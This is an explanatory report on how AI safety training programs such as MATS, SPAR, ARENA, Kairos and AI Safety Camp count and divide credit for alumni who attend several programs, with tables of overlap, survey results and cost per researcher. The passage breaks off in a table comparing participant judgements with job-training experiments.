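# How credit is divided when AI safety researchers attend several training programs

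## The training programs and how often researchers attend several

AI safety studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, through technical research on the systems and work on how companies and governments should manage them. Many AI safety researchers entered the field through short training programs, which nonprofits, student groups and AI companies run outside the usual degree system. Here, a program means any organised step towards AI safety research, from a university reading group to a paid fellowship at an AI company. Donors fund many of these programs, and both donors and program staff want to know what the training achieves. They usually judge this by what participants go on to do. This is harder when someone has attended two or more programs, because each program can count the same job or paper among its results.

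Naci Cankaya, for example, did research on AI hardware under one mentor at SPAR and another at MATS, two of the larger programs. Cankaya now works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on ways to verify international agreements about AI. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* features Cankaya's career among its testimonials, and SPAR could fairly feature it too.

### From reading groups to company fellowships

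A researcher's first contact with the field is often a university group, where students read and discuss AI safety papers during term. Kairos, a nonprofit that began in 2024, supports the organisers of these groups through its Pathfinder Fellowship. The fellowship lasts a semester, according to Kairos' *Apply to be a mentor for Pathfinder*, and offers organisers money for group expenses and a more experienced organiser as a mentor. Kairos (2026) reported that the fellowship has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, handed responsibility for funding most university AI safety groups to Kairos. Pathfinder's totals leave out the students who only attend the groups, who presumably far outnumber the organisers.

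Introductory courses teach similar material with a fixed syllabus. BlueDot Impact runs the best known of them, and others borrow its readings. AI Safety Collab, an eight-week course that the European network ENAIS ran in summer 2025, used BlueDot's curriculum for its governance track. Its track on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) used a textbook, the AI Safety Atlas. The course was open to people of any background who were fairly new to the subject.

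ARENA is a bootcamp and is much more selective. It teaches full-time for five weeks at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office that safety organisations share. Participants program in pairs as they study neural networks, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), reinforcement learning and the evaluation of language models, and then do a short project. ARENA reported that its eighth edition, in May and June 2026, drew 571 applications and that 26 people completed it.

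Part-time research projects let people try research without leaving a job or degree. In SPAR, which Kairos also runs, participants work remotely under a mentor for three months. They commit 5 to 20 hours a week, according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, and present their results at a Demo Day that safety organisations attend. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. Kairos received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months before, and expected to accept well over 500 people. AI Safety Camp, an older program, works similarly, with small teams forming around a proposed project.

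MATS is a full-time mentored fellowship that gives fellows a stipend, housing and a computing budget for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and more than 80% of applicants get one, so the program can occupy someone for over a year. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, the program planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors that summer, its largest cohort up to then. The same year, MATS added a ten-week autumn cohort and moved to three cohorts a year. By its own count, 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021.

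LASR Labs runs a comparable fellowship in London, which lasts 13 weeks according to Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site. ERA, in Cambridge, is smaller and leans more towards governance. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists 24 people, each with a research project in technical safety, technical governance or AI governance. In 2023 ERA was an eight-week summer program.

AI companies have added their own fellowships. The Anthropic Fellows Program supports outside researchers for several months of safety research with mentors from the company. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors, either remotely or from Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley, and should produce a substantial piece of research by the end, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. They get a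 stipend and computing support but no access to OpenAI's internal systems.

People do not attend these programs in a strict order. One member of ERA's 2026 cohort had already completed both LASR and MATS. Of the 26 people who finished ARENA that summer, eight came from AI safety work or fellowships, a category in which ARENA included independent researchers and people who had just left another program. Still, people who attend several programs are often doing what the programs recommend. MATS advises prospective applicants to gain research experience at SPAR or PIBBSS (a fellowship that recruits from other academic disciplines) and technical skill at ARENA or another bootcamp, ML4Good. A speaker from MATS has given careers advice in ARENA's final week. LASR, PIBBSS and Pivotal, another research fellowship, have also worked from the same London office as ARENA.

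### Outcomes and counterfactuals

The outcome programs cite most is a placement, which means an alumnus takes a job or funded position in AI safety. They also cite publications, organisations that alumni have founded, and research leads, who are researchers that set and direct their own agenda, alone or with a team. Admission to another program can also count. When ARENA advertised its seventh edition, it listed alumni who had gone on to MATS, LASR and Pivotal alongside those who had become engineers at safety organisations. Whatever an alumnus achieves after the second program is then potentially an outcome of both.

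Some of these events would have happened even without the program that preceded them. At the end of ARENA's 2026 course, six of the 26 participants had full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months, but all six had received their offers before the course began. A count of participants in safety jobs by the autumn would include them, even though ARENA could not have helped them get those jobs. ARENA itself described only two cases as counterfactual. In both, a hiring process had begun because the participant was at ARENA and LISA.

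A counterfactual is what would have happened without something, here usually a program. The program's effect on a career is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual. Suppose a physicist finishes a fellowship in September and starts a safety job in October. If she would otherwise have stayed in physics for good, the fellowship added a whole career to the field. If she would have found the same job the following April, it added six months. This is called acceleration, which means bringing forward a step that would have happened later anyway. If she already had the job offer before the fellowship started, the fellowship didn't help her get the job, though it may have made her better at the work. Her career record looks the same in all three cases because it doesn't show what she would have done without the fellowship, which nobody can observe.

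People in the field also use "counterfactual" as praise, which can make it unclear how large an effect they are claiming. Marius Hobbhahn, who attended MATS in the winter of 2022–23 and now heads the research organisation Apollo Research, says on MATS's home page that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". A 2025 fellow in ERA's *Alumni outcomes* credits ERA with "a big counterfactual impact" on a paper called *Deep Ignorance*, and explains that advice at ERA led to a greater effort to get the work in front of people at AI companies. This seems to be a smaller claim, that without ERA the same paper would have reached fewer of the right readers.

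A program's estimated effect also depends on what researchers would have done without it. Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, has argued that the right comparison for MATS is a world in which junior researchers apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails. On that view, the alternative is poor and MATS has a large effect. Kidd gave two reasons. Good mentors are scarce, and MATS was then rejecting about 85% of applicants, including many capable people who could find nothing better. Thomas Larsen, an alumnus, says on the MATS home page that without the program he would have been teaching himself a branch of mathematics because he liked it.

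Kidd's comparison is too pessimistic for someone who could have gone to LASR or a company fellowship instead. It is hard to tell how many people are in that position, because the numbers of programs and applicants have both grown. ARENA's 26 finishers came from a pool more than twenty times as large, and MATS made about 120 offers from some 2,200 applications in summer 2026. A strong candidate may well hold two offers, while a borderline one may have been lucky to get any.

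### How many people attend more than one

The broadest count of repeated attendance comes from Christopher Clay, who checked the LinkedIn profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine "late-stage" fellowships, those that Clay thought could lead straight to a job. The nine are MATS, ERA, Pivotal and PIBBSS; GovAI and IAPS, which research AI policy; Talos, which prepares people for policy careers in Europe; Tarbell, a journalism fellowship; and Apart, which supports research projects. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty (12.4%) had done one before and 72 (11.1%) one after. These two groups add up to 152, so about 13 people must have done both, and therefore at least three fellowships in total.

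| Fellowship | Profiles | Any other fellowship | One before | One after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 20.6% | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 20.3% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 29.8% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 25.4% | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 32.3% | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 21.2% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 25.8% | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
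| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| All | 647 | 21.5% | 12.4% | 11.1% |

MATS alumni were about twice as likely to have attended another fellowship before MATS as after it, while for ERA alumni the ratio was roughly reversed. The MATS pattern did not surprise Clay, given the program's prestige, but the ERA pattern was somewhat surprising because Clay considers ERA as prestigious and competitive as most of the other fellowships. Clay suggested that ERA may work more as a feeder for other programs, which will matter for any rule that splits credit by order of attendance.

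Clay also counted direct moves between pairs of programs, in either direction. MATS had 13 with SPAR, 9 with AI Safety Camp and 7 with ARENA, which people tend to encounter earlier. In governance, GovAI had 13 with ERA, 9 with IAPS and 7 with Talos. People whom two programs can both claim are therefore concentrated in particular pairs, so a funder who supports both MATS and SPAR, for example, should expect more of them than the average suggests.

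The percentages for single fellowships are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Clay found nine moves between GovAI and IAPS, yet only four of the twelve IAPS profiles show any other fellowship, so most of those nine people presumably appear only in the GovAI row. The rows also add up to 665, 18 more than the total, which suggests that Clay counted some people under two fellowships and others under one. A fellowship's percentage therefore depends in part on which row its shared alumni were counted in, and this could change the percentages for the smallest rows substantially.

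The 21.5% figure probably understates how many programs people attend. People often leave junior programs off LinkedIn once they have a more prestigious one to list, as Clay acknowledged, so links with SPAR, AI Safety Camp and ARENA are the most likely to be missing. Counting fellowships leaves out most reading groups and introductory courses. The profiles also include current participants and recent alumni, who have had little time to attend another program. This mostly affects the "after" column, especially for a program growing as fast as MATS.

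Clay's data also leave out many alumni. Clay estimated that the profiles represent a third to a half of all alumni, which looks right for MATS. Clay had 218 MATS profiles, and MATS counted 446 fellows around January 2026, probably some months after Clay collected the data. The true number of people with several fellowships must then be well above 139, but it is less clear whether the true percentage is also higher. One reader of Clay's results suspected that many of the missing alumni had left the field and no longer mention the program, and people who leave have probably attended fewer fellowships than people who stay. If so, missing these alumni raises Clay's percentage, which partly offsets the reduction from omitting junior programs.

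The public biographies of ERA's 2026 fellows allow a small check on Clay's data. Five of the 24 fellows name ARENA, LASR, MATS, SPAR or Talos, a sixth mentions a BlueDot course, and a seventh mentions a research fellowship at the Institute for Law and AI. Excluding the BlueDot course, a quarter of the cohort lists a comparable program before or alongside ERA, compared with 9.5% beforehand in Clay's data. The sample is small, and fellows have good reason to mention other fellowships in a biography written for ERA. But the difference is in the direction one would expect if LinkedIn profiles leave out some of the programs people attended.

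Some people repeat the same program. In reply to Clay, another reader reported finding that, on average, about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before. Repeating a program doesn't raise the question of how to divide credit between programs, but adding up cohort sizes counts the person twice. Clay thought it inefficient that over a tenth of fellows went on to another fellowship. The reader with the MATS figure disagreed and compared it to undergraduates doing several internships before they graduate. Another reader suggested that a fellowship is in effect three months of funding and mentorship for a career change, and that some people need six months. On either view, the second program has some value, but it remains unclear how much it contributes to the eventual job.

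MATS could in principle have the best data, because it asks applicants about their history, but the summer 2026 application form swapped two sets of follow-up questions. Applicants who ticked "research program" were asked about courses, and vice versa. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* warns that the names of specific programs are therefore reliable only for applicants who ticked both. The analysts could still count how many kinds of involvement each applicant had ticked, but this count barely predicted whether a mentor would rank the applicant for a place, scoring 0.525 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mentors do not seem to reward a long list in itself, though the count is too crude to show whether ARENA or SPAR in particular helps people get in.

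A better count may come from Kairos, which is piloting a database called Talent Commons with several other organisations that train people for the field. They share information about participants and job applicants with those people's consent, and Kairos hopes the database will eventually support a system for tracking the impact of programs. If it held records from all the main programs, nobody would have to reconstruct attendance from LinkedIn.

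## How impact reports claim the same career

In a comment on Holton and Yagudin's assessment of AI Safety Camp for Arb Research, one researcher described how they entered the field. They had just left a job, and they spent four months studying and working on a camp project. The project's mentors spent a lot of time in the online community of EleutherAI, a research group, so the researcher joined it too, which led them to BlueDot's introductory course. They then attended MATS and did about a year of independent research on a grant.

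Three programs can count this career, but on different dates and for different reasons. Holton and Yagudin's method would count it only if the person had published nothing on AI before the camp and later published something unrelated to the camp project, so the grant alone would not qualify. BlueDot advertises the share of graduates who land what it calls impactful roles within six months, by which time this person was probably at MATS. MATS counts everyone who takes part, and separately reports the share of its older alumni who now work in AI safety. One of the camp's organisers replied that they would add the whole route, including MATS, to a sheet of individual stories, which is detail that published totals rarely include.

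Suppose, in a more recent case, that someone finishes a SPAR project in December 2025, attends ARENA in January, spends the summer at MATS and starts a safety job in October. ARENA surveyed that cohort on 6 February, so it would have recorded this person as applying for jobs or planning to. MATS would have added them to its total in the summer. Kairos, which runs SPAR, would find the job if it looked up its alumni after October. All three records would be correct even if none mentioned the other programs.

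### Three claims about an alumnus

"Our alumnus now works in AI safety" describes where someone works, and anyone with a list of alumni can check it. "We helped" adds that the program was useful to the person's career. "This would not have happened without us" is a counterfactual claim and is much harder to support. When Holton and Yagudin surveyed the camp's alumni, 4 of the 24 who replied called the camp pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them in that direction but that they were already heading there. By their own account, the camp helped all twelve, but only four came close to saying they would not have started without it.

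Even a simple figure for how many alumni work in the field depends on its wording. In advertising its winter 2027 round, LASR Labs wrote that 90% of alumni "have gone on to work in AI safety/security". MATS wrote that 80% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 "are working" in the field. Someone who took a safety job and left the field after a year would count for LASR but not for MATS. MATS also leaves out recent fellows, who have had less time to find work. It gave the same 80% figure in a later announcement, and it is unclear whether it had checked again.

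Both MATS announcements also say how many researchers the program has "accelerated", first 450+ and then 500+. These totals are close to MATS's own count of its fellows, so they seem to include everyone who took part. The word fairly describes MATS's aim, since Ryan Kidd has said that the program's main goal is to speed people into safety careers. But using it to report results turns a count of participants into a claim that MATS helped every one of them.

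ARENA, Kairos, and Holton and Yagudin each made a more specific claim, but the three claims are hard to compare because they cover different people and outcomes.

| | ARENA, seventh edition | Kairos | AI Safety Camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | 29 participants | Past participants, number not given | 101 participants from three camps |
| Date of the outcome | Last day of the course | When Kairos searched, in 2026 | Any time after the camp |
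| Outcome | Hiring processes and job plans | Full-time role at a "core" safety organisation | First publication on AI or AI safety |
| Main figure | 4 people in hiring processes | About 80 people in roles | 5–10% became researchers |
| Claimed as counterfactual or mainly its own | 1 hiring process | "A large fraction" | All of the 5–10% |

### ARENA's hiring processes

ARENA surveyed all 29 participants before its seventh edition and again on the last day. On the last day, four were in hiring processes for technical safety jobs, and ARENA described one of these as a direct result of doing the course at LISA. It reported no confirmed jobs. ARENA's summary lists another 24 people who were applying or planning to apply, but its detailed figures, 14 and 11, add up to 25.

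These figures probably understate how many of the cohort entered the field, because a survey on the last day misses jobs that people find later. They give a clearer picture of what people learned. Participants estimated that they would have needed 9.4 weeks to learn the material alone, compared with four weeks of teaching. By that estimate, ARENA saved them about five weeks. This may be too low for people who would have given up on their own. One participant in the eighth edition told ARENA that the main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen".

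ARENA's wording about jobs has changed between editions. Its report on the sixth edition, which had 27 participants, cited four confirmed full-time positions as signs of its impact. The offers were "to pursue (or to continue pursuing)" safety work, so at least some of the four people may already have been in the field. For the eighth edition, ARENA said that the confirmed offers came before the course, which is much more useful to a reader. But the two cases it called "counterfactual placements" were hiring processes that had not yet led to jobs. The LISA office may also deserve part of the credit for them, and a hiring process that began over lunch there doesn't show that the candidate would otherwise have failed to find a safety job.

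None of these three impact reports counts admission to another program as an outcome, but ARENA did when it advertised its ninth edition, putting admissions to MATS, LASR and Pivotal ahead of engineering jobs. An ARENA graduate who gets into MATS is therefore both a success for ARENA and part of MATS's intake.

ARENA's first criterion for success is attracting strong participants, and in its eighth report it counted earlier experience in AI safety as a sign of strength. All three programs could therefore count someone who goes from SPAR to ARENA to MATS as a good result or a good recruit before that person has had a job in the field.

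### Kairos's 80 people

When Kairos announced a two-year, $50 million grant from Coefficient Giving, it reported that around 80 people had gone into full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after taking part in its programs. To find them, it had an AI agent search for past participants who now held such roles, then checked each match by hand. Kairos calls the estimate conservative, and as a headcount it probably is, because the search will have missed some people and Kairos excluded employers it did not consider committed to AI safety.

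Kairos did not say how many participants it searched for. In an earlier job advertisement, it wrote that it had trained over 600 people in its first year through SPAR and Pathfinder. Dividing 80 by 600 would not give a placement rate, because Kairos has trained many more people since then and its records may also include people who took part before Kairos existed. SPAR was already running when Kairos introduced itself as the program's new home, and Kairos took over the Global Challenges Project, a series of workshops for people moving into AI safety or biosecurity careers, only in 2026. If the records go back that far, some of the 80 are evidence that SPAR or the workshops are useful, but not that Kairos runs them well.

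Kairos also claimed credit for many of these careers. It wrote that it had been the "primary mediator" of the journey into AI safety for "a very large fraction" of the 80. In a footnote it was more cautious about what would have happened without it, but still believed that "a large fraction of these outcomes are predominantly attributable to Kairos's efforts". It based this on its focus on the start of people's careers, on surveys before and after its programs, and on the fact that many of the 80 had encountered only Kairos programs.

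Early contact is weak evidence of a program's impact, because the earlier a program reaches someone, the more time other programs have to contribute before that person gets a job. Kairos is also not always the first contact. Most Pathfinder organisers presumably knew about the field when they applied, and Kairos recommends its workshops for people "previously introduced into AI safety" who have yet to move into full-time work. Such a workshop may still be decisive, but by getting someone to act rather than by reaching them early.

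Kairos also said that many of the 80 had attended only its own programs, which is more informative. If so, no other program can claim those placements, and there is no credit to divide between programs. But this depends on complete histories, and people often leave short programs off their public profiles. It also doesn't show what these people would have done otherwise. Without SPAR, the same person might have joined AI Safety Camp or simply applied for jobs. Kairos didn't give a number for "many", so the share of the total is unclear.

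Surveys before and after a program can show that participants changed their plans, but not whether the program or something else that happened during that semester or three-month project caused the change. Kairos noted that many people now trace their interest to events such as Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability led the company to restrict its release. Kairos has also seen its most promising participants move much faster. It now expects them to have an impact within about five to nine months instead of one to three years, and it thinks the main reason is that people feel more urgency. People who feel that urgency would probably have looked for another way into the field without Kairos.

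The figure of 80 is fairly good evidence about where Kairos's alumni work. Kairos probably helped many of them, but the reasons it gives don't show how many would have stayed out of the field without it.

### AI Safety Camp's new researchers

Holton and Yagudin tried to estimate that number for AI Safety Camp. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment from Arb for $10,000. Arb's two directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp. They and the organisers could comment before publication, although Sam Holton investigated independently. The assessment gives Leech as a typical example of a researcher the camp produced.

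Because so few people had answered the survey, Holton and Yagudin also researched the careers of 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were all online. They found 21 people who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had published something afterwards, not counting the camp project or work that followed from it. They then removed people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, who were more likely to have moved into safety anyway. This left eight of the 101 people (7.9%) whose careers had plausibly changed direction.

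The survey figure was higher, at 16.7% (4 of 24), but people with strong opinions are more likely to reply. If the camp was pivotal for nobody else among its 249 participants, the share falls to 1.6%. Holton and Yagudin preferred the 7.9% figure and settled on a range of 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

The estimate depends heavily on the step from 21 people to eight, which uses someone's past to guess what they would have done without the camp. This step can wrongly exclude an experienced machine learning researcher whom the camp persuaded to work on safety, or wrongly include a newcomer who would have found another program. Holton and Yagudin acknowledged that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so some apparent converts may not have needed it.

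The cost figures add more uncertainty. The organisers proposed to spend between $60,000 and $300,000 a year, and Holton and Yagudin assumed about 100 participants, of whom five to ten would become new researchers:

| Yearly spending | 5 new researchers | 10 new researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 each | $6,000 each |
| $300,000 | $60,000 each | $30,000 each |

The headline range of $12,000–30,000 uses the two middle values and omits the cheapest and most expensive cases. At the 1.6% conversion rate, the cost would be roughly $37,000 to $187,000.

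These figures include only the camp's own spending. The researcher who went from the camp to MATS also used part of MATS's budget and then a grant. If both programs divided their own costs by the number of researchers they produced, each would count this person as one whole researcher, and neither would include the full cost of their training. Holton accepted a similar point from Kidd, that cost per researcher does not allow a clean comparison between programs at different stages of a career. One of the camp's organisers said Arb had also asked alumni about the other programs they had attended, for a second report.

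### Adding up placements

Readers can't easily tell from public claims how many outcomes two programs share. Apollo Research, for example, appears in the claims of at least four programs. AI Safety Camp's organisers listed two founders and four jobs there. MATS lists Apollo among the organisations its alumni co-founded, and LASR and ARENA both say it has employed their alumni. These lists omit people's names, so a reader can't tell whether the two founders that AI Safety Camp counted are also MATS alumni.

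Headcount overlap means that the same person appears in the totals of several programs. Suppose one program reports 60 placements and another reports 40, and 15 people attended both. Adding the totals counts those 15 twice, so the number of people with jobs is

60 + 40 − 15 = 85, not 100.

If only the two totals are known, the answer could be anywhere from 60, if everyone in the smaller group also attended the other program, to 100, if nobody attended both. With three programs, subtracting the overlap of each pair removes the people who attended all three from the count entirely, so they have to be added back. In practice it is easier to merge the lists of names and delete duplicates, which a shared database like Talent Commons could make possible.

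MATS wrote that more than 200 of its alumni worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other named organisations. Together with Kairos's 80, the total could be anywhere from a little over 200 people to more than 280, depending on how many people both groups counted. Some overlap is likely, because Clay found that people moved between MATS and SPAR. But MATS and Kairos also used different dates and lists of employers, so combining their lists would require a common definition of a placement.

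Overlap does no harm when readers look at each report separately. Both programs in the example trained the 15 people, and an applicant who wants to know where alumni end up should see them in both reports. But a funder who adds the two totals together counts those people twice. If each program cost $1 million, the funder would calculate $20,000 per placement using 100 placements, when the correct figure for 85 people is about $23,500.

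Counting each person once gives the correct headcount, 85, but doesn't measure the programs' effect. If 30 of those people would have found safety jobs without either program, the two programs together added 55 people to the field. The overlap also doesn't show how to divide credit for the 15 people who attended both. Each of them may have needed both programs, only one, or neither. If someone needed both, each program could truthfully claim that the placement would not have happened without it.

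### What programs publish about their effects

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, examined the public claims of 17 programs in 2026. She used AI to find the claims and then checked every figure against the live page. No program had published a comparison group, whether of rejected applicants, similar people who had not applied, or people assigned at random. No program had set its measures of success before a cohort began. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, two published caveats alongside their main figure, and one gave a full cost per outcome.

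The 17 cases overlap slightly, because Thomas-Walters listed Kairos as an organisation and also three of the programs it runs. Her count of two response rates may also be slightly strict, because MATS published a rate of 46% for its alumni survey, Holton and Yagudin gave about 10% for theirs, and ARENA surveyed its whole cohort. These details don't affect her main finding about comparison groups. She also found that every program that mentioned a counterfactual relied on participants' own answers, though Holton and Yagudin's research into careers is a partial exception.

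The programs already have much of what they would need for a comparison. They score their applicants and hold contact details for the people they reject, including near-miss applicants, whose scores were close to the admission threshold. If near-miss applicants got safety jobs almost as often as participants with similar scores, a high placement rate would mostly reflect whom the program selected. Thomas-Walters added that a placement makes the field larger only if the employer would not have hired someone equally good. Otherwise, the participant displaces someone who would have done the job as well. None of the 17 had published anything on this.

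Thomas-Walters noticed that better-funded programs tended to publish less about their methods. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in great detail several times without publishing the results, and that he expected it had done the same for its other large grantees. He thought the difference in publishing was a selection effect, because AI Safety Camp had commissioned a public assessment after struggling to raise money, while well-funded programs had less reason to do so.

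Kidd is well placed to know about the investigations of MATS, but he was stating an expectation about the other grantees. If he is right, some programs have had much more scrutiny than their public reports show. But a detailed investigation may still lack a comparison group, and outsiders cannot check whether these had one or how they treated people who had attended several programs. Coefficient Giving supports ARENA and Kairos as well as MATS, so it could ask all three for alumni lists and look for shared names, which a donor with only the public reports cannot do.

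ML4Good, a bootcamp not among the 17, gave some support to Kidd's point. After reading the audit, it published an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment included a response rate and a full cost per outcome, but no comparison group, which ML4Good said it would aim to add for its next cohort.

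## Asking alumni what would have happened without the program

A program without a comparison group can still ask its alumni what they would have done without it. Alumni know things that outsiders can't look up, such as which other offers they held and how close they came to giving up. But the question is hard to answer, especially for someone who could have chosen between several programs.

### What the respondent has to imagine

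To say whether she would have her job without MATS, an alumna who now works in AI safety has to decide which other programs would still exist. She then has to guess whether one of them would have admitted her, and predict where she would be working now in either case.

Suppose she thinks she had a 40% chance of getting into another fellowship. With that fellowship, she would have had a 75% chance of a safety job by now, and without any fellowship a 25% chance. Her overall chance of a job without MATS is then

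0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 25% = 45%.

| Meaning of "without MATS" | Chance of a safety job now | Chance of no safety job |
|---|---|---|
| She can apply elsewhere | 45% | 55% |
| Another fellowship admits her | 75% | 25% |
| She attends no program | 25% | 75% |

She could give any of the three answers with the same beliefs about what would have happened. The first row is closest to the removal effect, which is how much an outcome would fall if one program vanished and all the others stayed. The last row is closer to the joint effect, which is how much it would fall if a set of programs vanished together. If the question doesn't specify which meaning is intended, each alumnus has to pick one, and the program's average mixes answers based on different meanings.

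The answer also depends on whether we imagine that MATS had rejected only her or had closed altogether. If it had closed, more than a hundred other strong candidates would have wanted places in the other fellowships, in addition to the usual applicants, though some MATS mentors might have taken people on through other programs.

Alumni of an early program have to think further ahead to answer. An ARENA graduate who went on to MATS and then to a job has to say whether MATS would have admitted them without ARENA. That depended on a mentor's judgement, and the graduate probably never learned the mentor's reasons.

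### The MATS alumni survey

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It received 72 replies, a 46% response rate. Ryan Kidd was still citing the results in 2026, when he said MATS was working on an updated impact analysis.

Kidd first cited the finding that 78% of respondents thought their publication would "possibly" or "probably" not exist if they had not attended MATS. This can hardly be a share of all 72 respondents, because only 68% of them, or about 49 people, had published any alignment research since starting the program. If it is a share of those 49, it represents about 38 alumni, which is 53% of respondents and 24% of everyone in the four programs.

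Combining "possibly" with "probably" also makes it unclear how large MATS's effect was. If all 38 people said "possibly" and meant a 20% chance, MATS would be responsible for about eight of their publications, compared with about 30 if they all said "probably" and meant 80%.

The figure also covers publications, not careers. The most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers share their work. A post about a summer project would not exist if its author had spent the summer elsewhere, but the author might have written something just as good about another project.

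MATS asked alumni whether the program had contributed to their progress in applying for jobs. Of the respondents, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. Only 8% said that MATS had not contributed to their progress. This is good evidence that alumni found MATS helpful, but not that they needed it to get the job.

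The report also gives a second 78% figure, easily confused with the first, for the share of respondents who were working on AI alignment or control, or doing alignment research independently. One of the alumni MATS quoted as an example was working on an AI Safety Camp project, so AI Safety Camp could also count that person.

Since MATS mainly aims to speed up careers, its figures on acceleration deserve as much attention as the 78%, and they are much lower. Ten percent of alumni said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. These figures don't measure how much sooner anyone started a career, and "more than six months" could mean seven months or three years.

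Readers also can't add the percentages together, because alumni seem to have been able to choose several answers. This is clearest from the replies to a later question, "Are there other impactful outcomes of MATS that you want to tell us about?" A founder of PRISM Eval, an AI safety organisation, replied that MATS had sped it up by more than six months, made it much better, and "possibly" made the difference to whether it existed. These answers are compatible if the founder thought that without MATS, PRISM Eval might never have started and, if it had, would have started later. Someone who had organised two conferences chose both "<6 months" and ">6 months", perhaps one for each conference.

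MATS also asked whether the program had made any outcome worse, and some replies describe in more detail what people would have done otherwise. One person would have spent more time learning to code and done some theoretical research later, but thought their total time on programming would have been about the same. Another, who attended in 2023, would have preferred to wait until 2024 because they had since learned more machine learning at ARENA. For this person, the realistic alternative was attending the same two programs in a different order, which they could not express by choosing between "possibly" and "probably".

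Thirty percent of respondents said they would have attended MATS without any stipend. They had probably already decided on this kind of work, and many would have kept looking for a way into the field. But being willing to work unpaid doesn't mean another mentor would have taken them on, so we can't use this figure to estimate how many would have succeeded without MATS.

### What a founder can know

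Marius Hobbhahn answered in the survey that Apollo Research "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". This is firmer than his statement on the MATS home page, which he qualified with "almost certainly". Other founders were less sure. Timaeus, a research organisation, answered that it was "very hard to say", but that something like its research agenda would probably have existed anyway and the program had probably brought it forward by more than a year.

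Hobbhahn knows when he had the idea for Apollo, what he was planning before MATS, and where he met the people he needed, so he is probably the best person to ask whether he would have founded it without MATS. He is less able to say whether someone else would have started a similar organisation, because that depends on the plans of people he may never have met.

His answer doesn't rule out that Apollo also needed AI Safety Camp, whose organisers count two Apollo founders among their alumni. If Apollo needed both programs, its founders could truthfully give both the same answer.

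This testimony also has a selection problem, because MATS collects it from organisations that exist. If someone dropped a plan to start an organisation in order to attend MATS, nobody would list the missing organisation as an outcome. Hobbhahn may still be right about Apollo, but a collection of founders' stories will tend to overstate the program's net effect on the number of organisations.

### BlueDot's 2022 cohort

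Memory is less of a problem if the program has a record of what people wanted beforehand. BlueDot has one for the 2022 run of its alignment course, which its staff ran while they were at EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group. They received 450 applications and made 342 offers. The application form asked about career plans and experience in AI safety. In January 2024, BlueDot surveyed the alumni and looked online for signs of their current work.

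BlueDot judged that 18 of the 342 people in the cohort were already working on AI safety when it accepted them. By 2024 the number had risen by 105 to 123, or about 36%. Of these 105 people, 20 had applied with a different career in mind or no career plan at all, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 already wanted to work on AI safety but had not yet started. BlueDot claims that the course helped them get impactful roles sooner and do better work in those roles.

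The estimate of BlueDot's effect depends mostly on those 85. If all 20 needed the course, and a share p of the 85 would be in the field by now without it, the course added

20 + 85 × (1 − p) people.

This is about 29 people at p = 90% and about 63 at p = 50%. BlueDot put the cost at £440 per student, or roughly £150,000 for 342 students. That comes to about £7,500 for each of the 20 people with no earlier plan, or £1,400 for each of the 105.

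The application forms are useful because people filled them in before gratitude or later success could affect their answers. But applicants also have a reason to sound committed, so some of the 85 may have been less settled than they seemed. Even sincere plans often come to nothing, and the course may have led some of these people to follow through. Both points suggest that 20 is too low.

There are also reasons to think the estimate is too high. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and AI safety received far more public attention over the following year. Some people with no plan in early 2022 would probably have become interested anyway. Alumni also had two years to attend SPAR, ARENA or MATS. If someone with no interest in AI safety took BlueDot's course and then attended MATS, the application form can't show how much either program contributed.

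### Comparing such answers with experiments

Researchers need an experiment that measures a program's effect to test whether people answer counterfactual questions accurately. They assign some applicants to the program at random, later compare them with the other applicants, and check the participants' own judgements against the difference. The available tests come from job training, business grants and public information, and their results are mixed.

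Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021), in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, used three experiments with American employment programs. The largest covered training under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), which was the main federal program for disadvantaged workers in the 1980s and 1990s. About 18 months after random assignment, interviewers asked participants whether the program had "helped you get a job or perform better on the job". Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2012), in *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, set the answers beside the measured effects:

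| Group | Said the program helped | Effect on having any job within 18 months | Effect on earnings over 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult men | 63% | +3 points | +$538 |
| Adult women | 65% | +3 points | +$751 |
| Young men | 67% | +1 point | −$777 |
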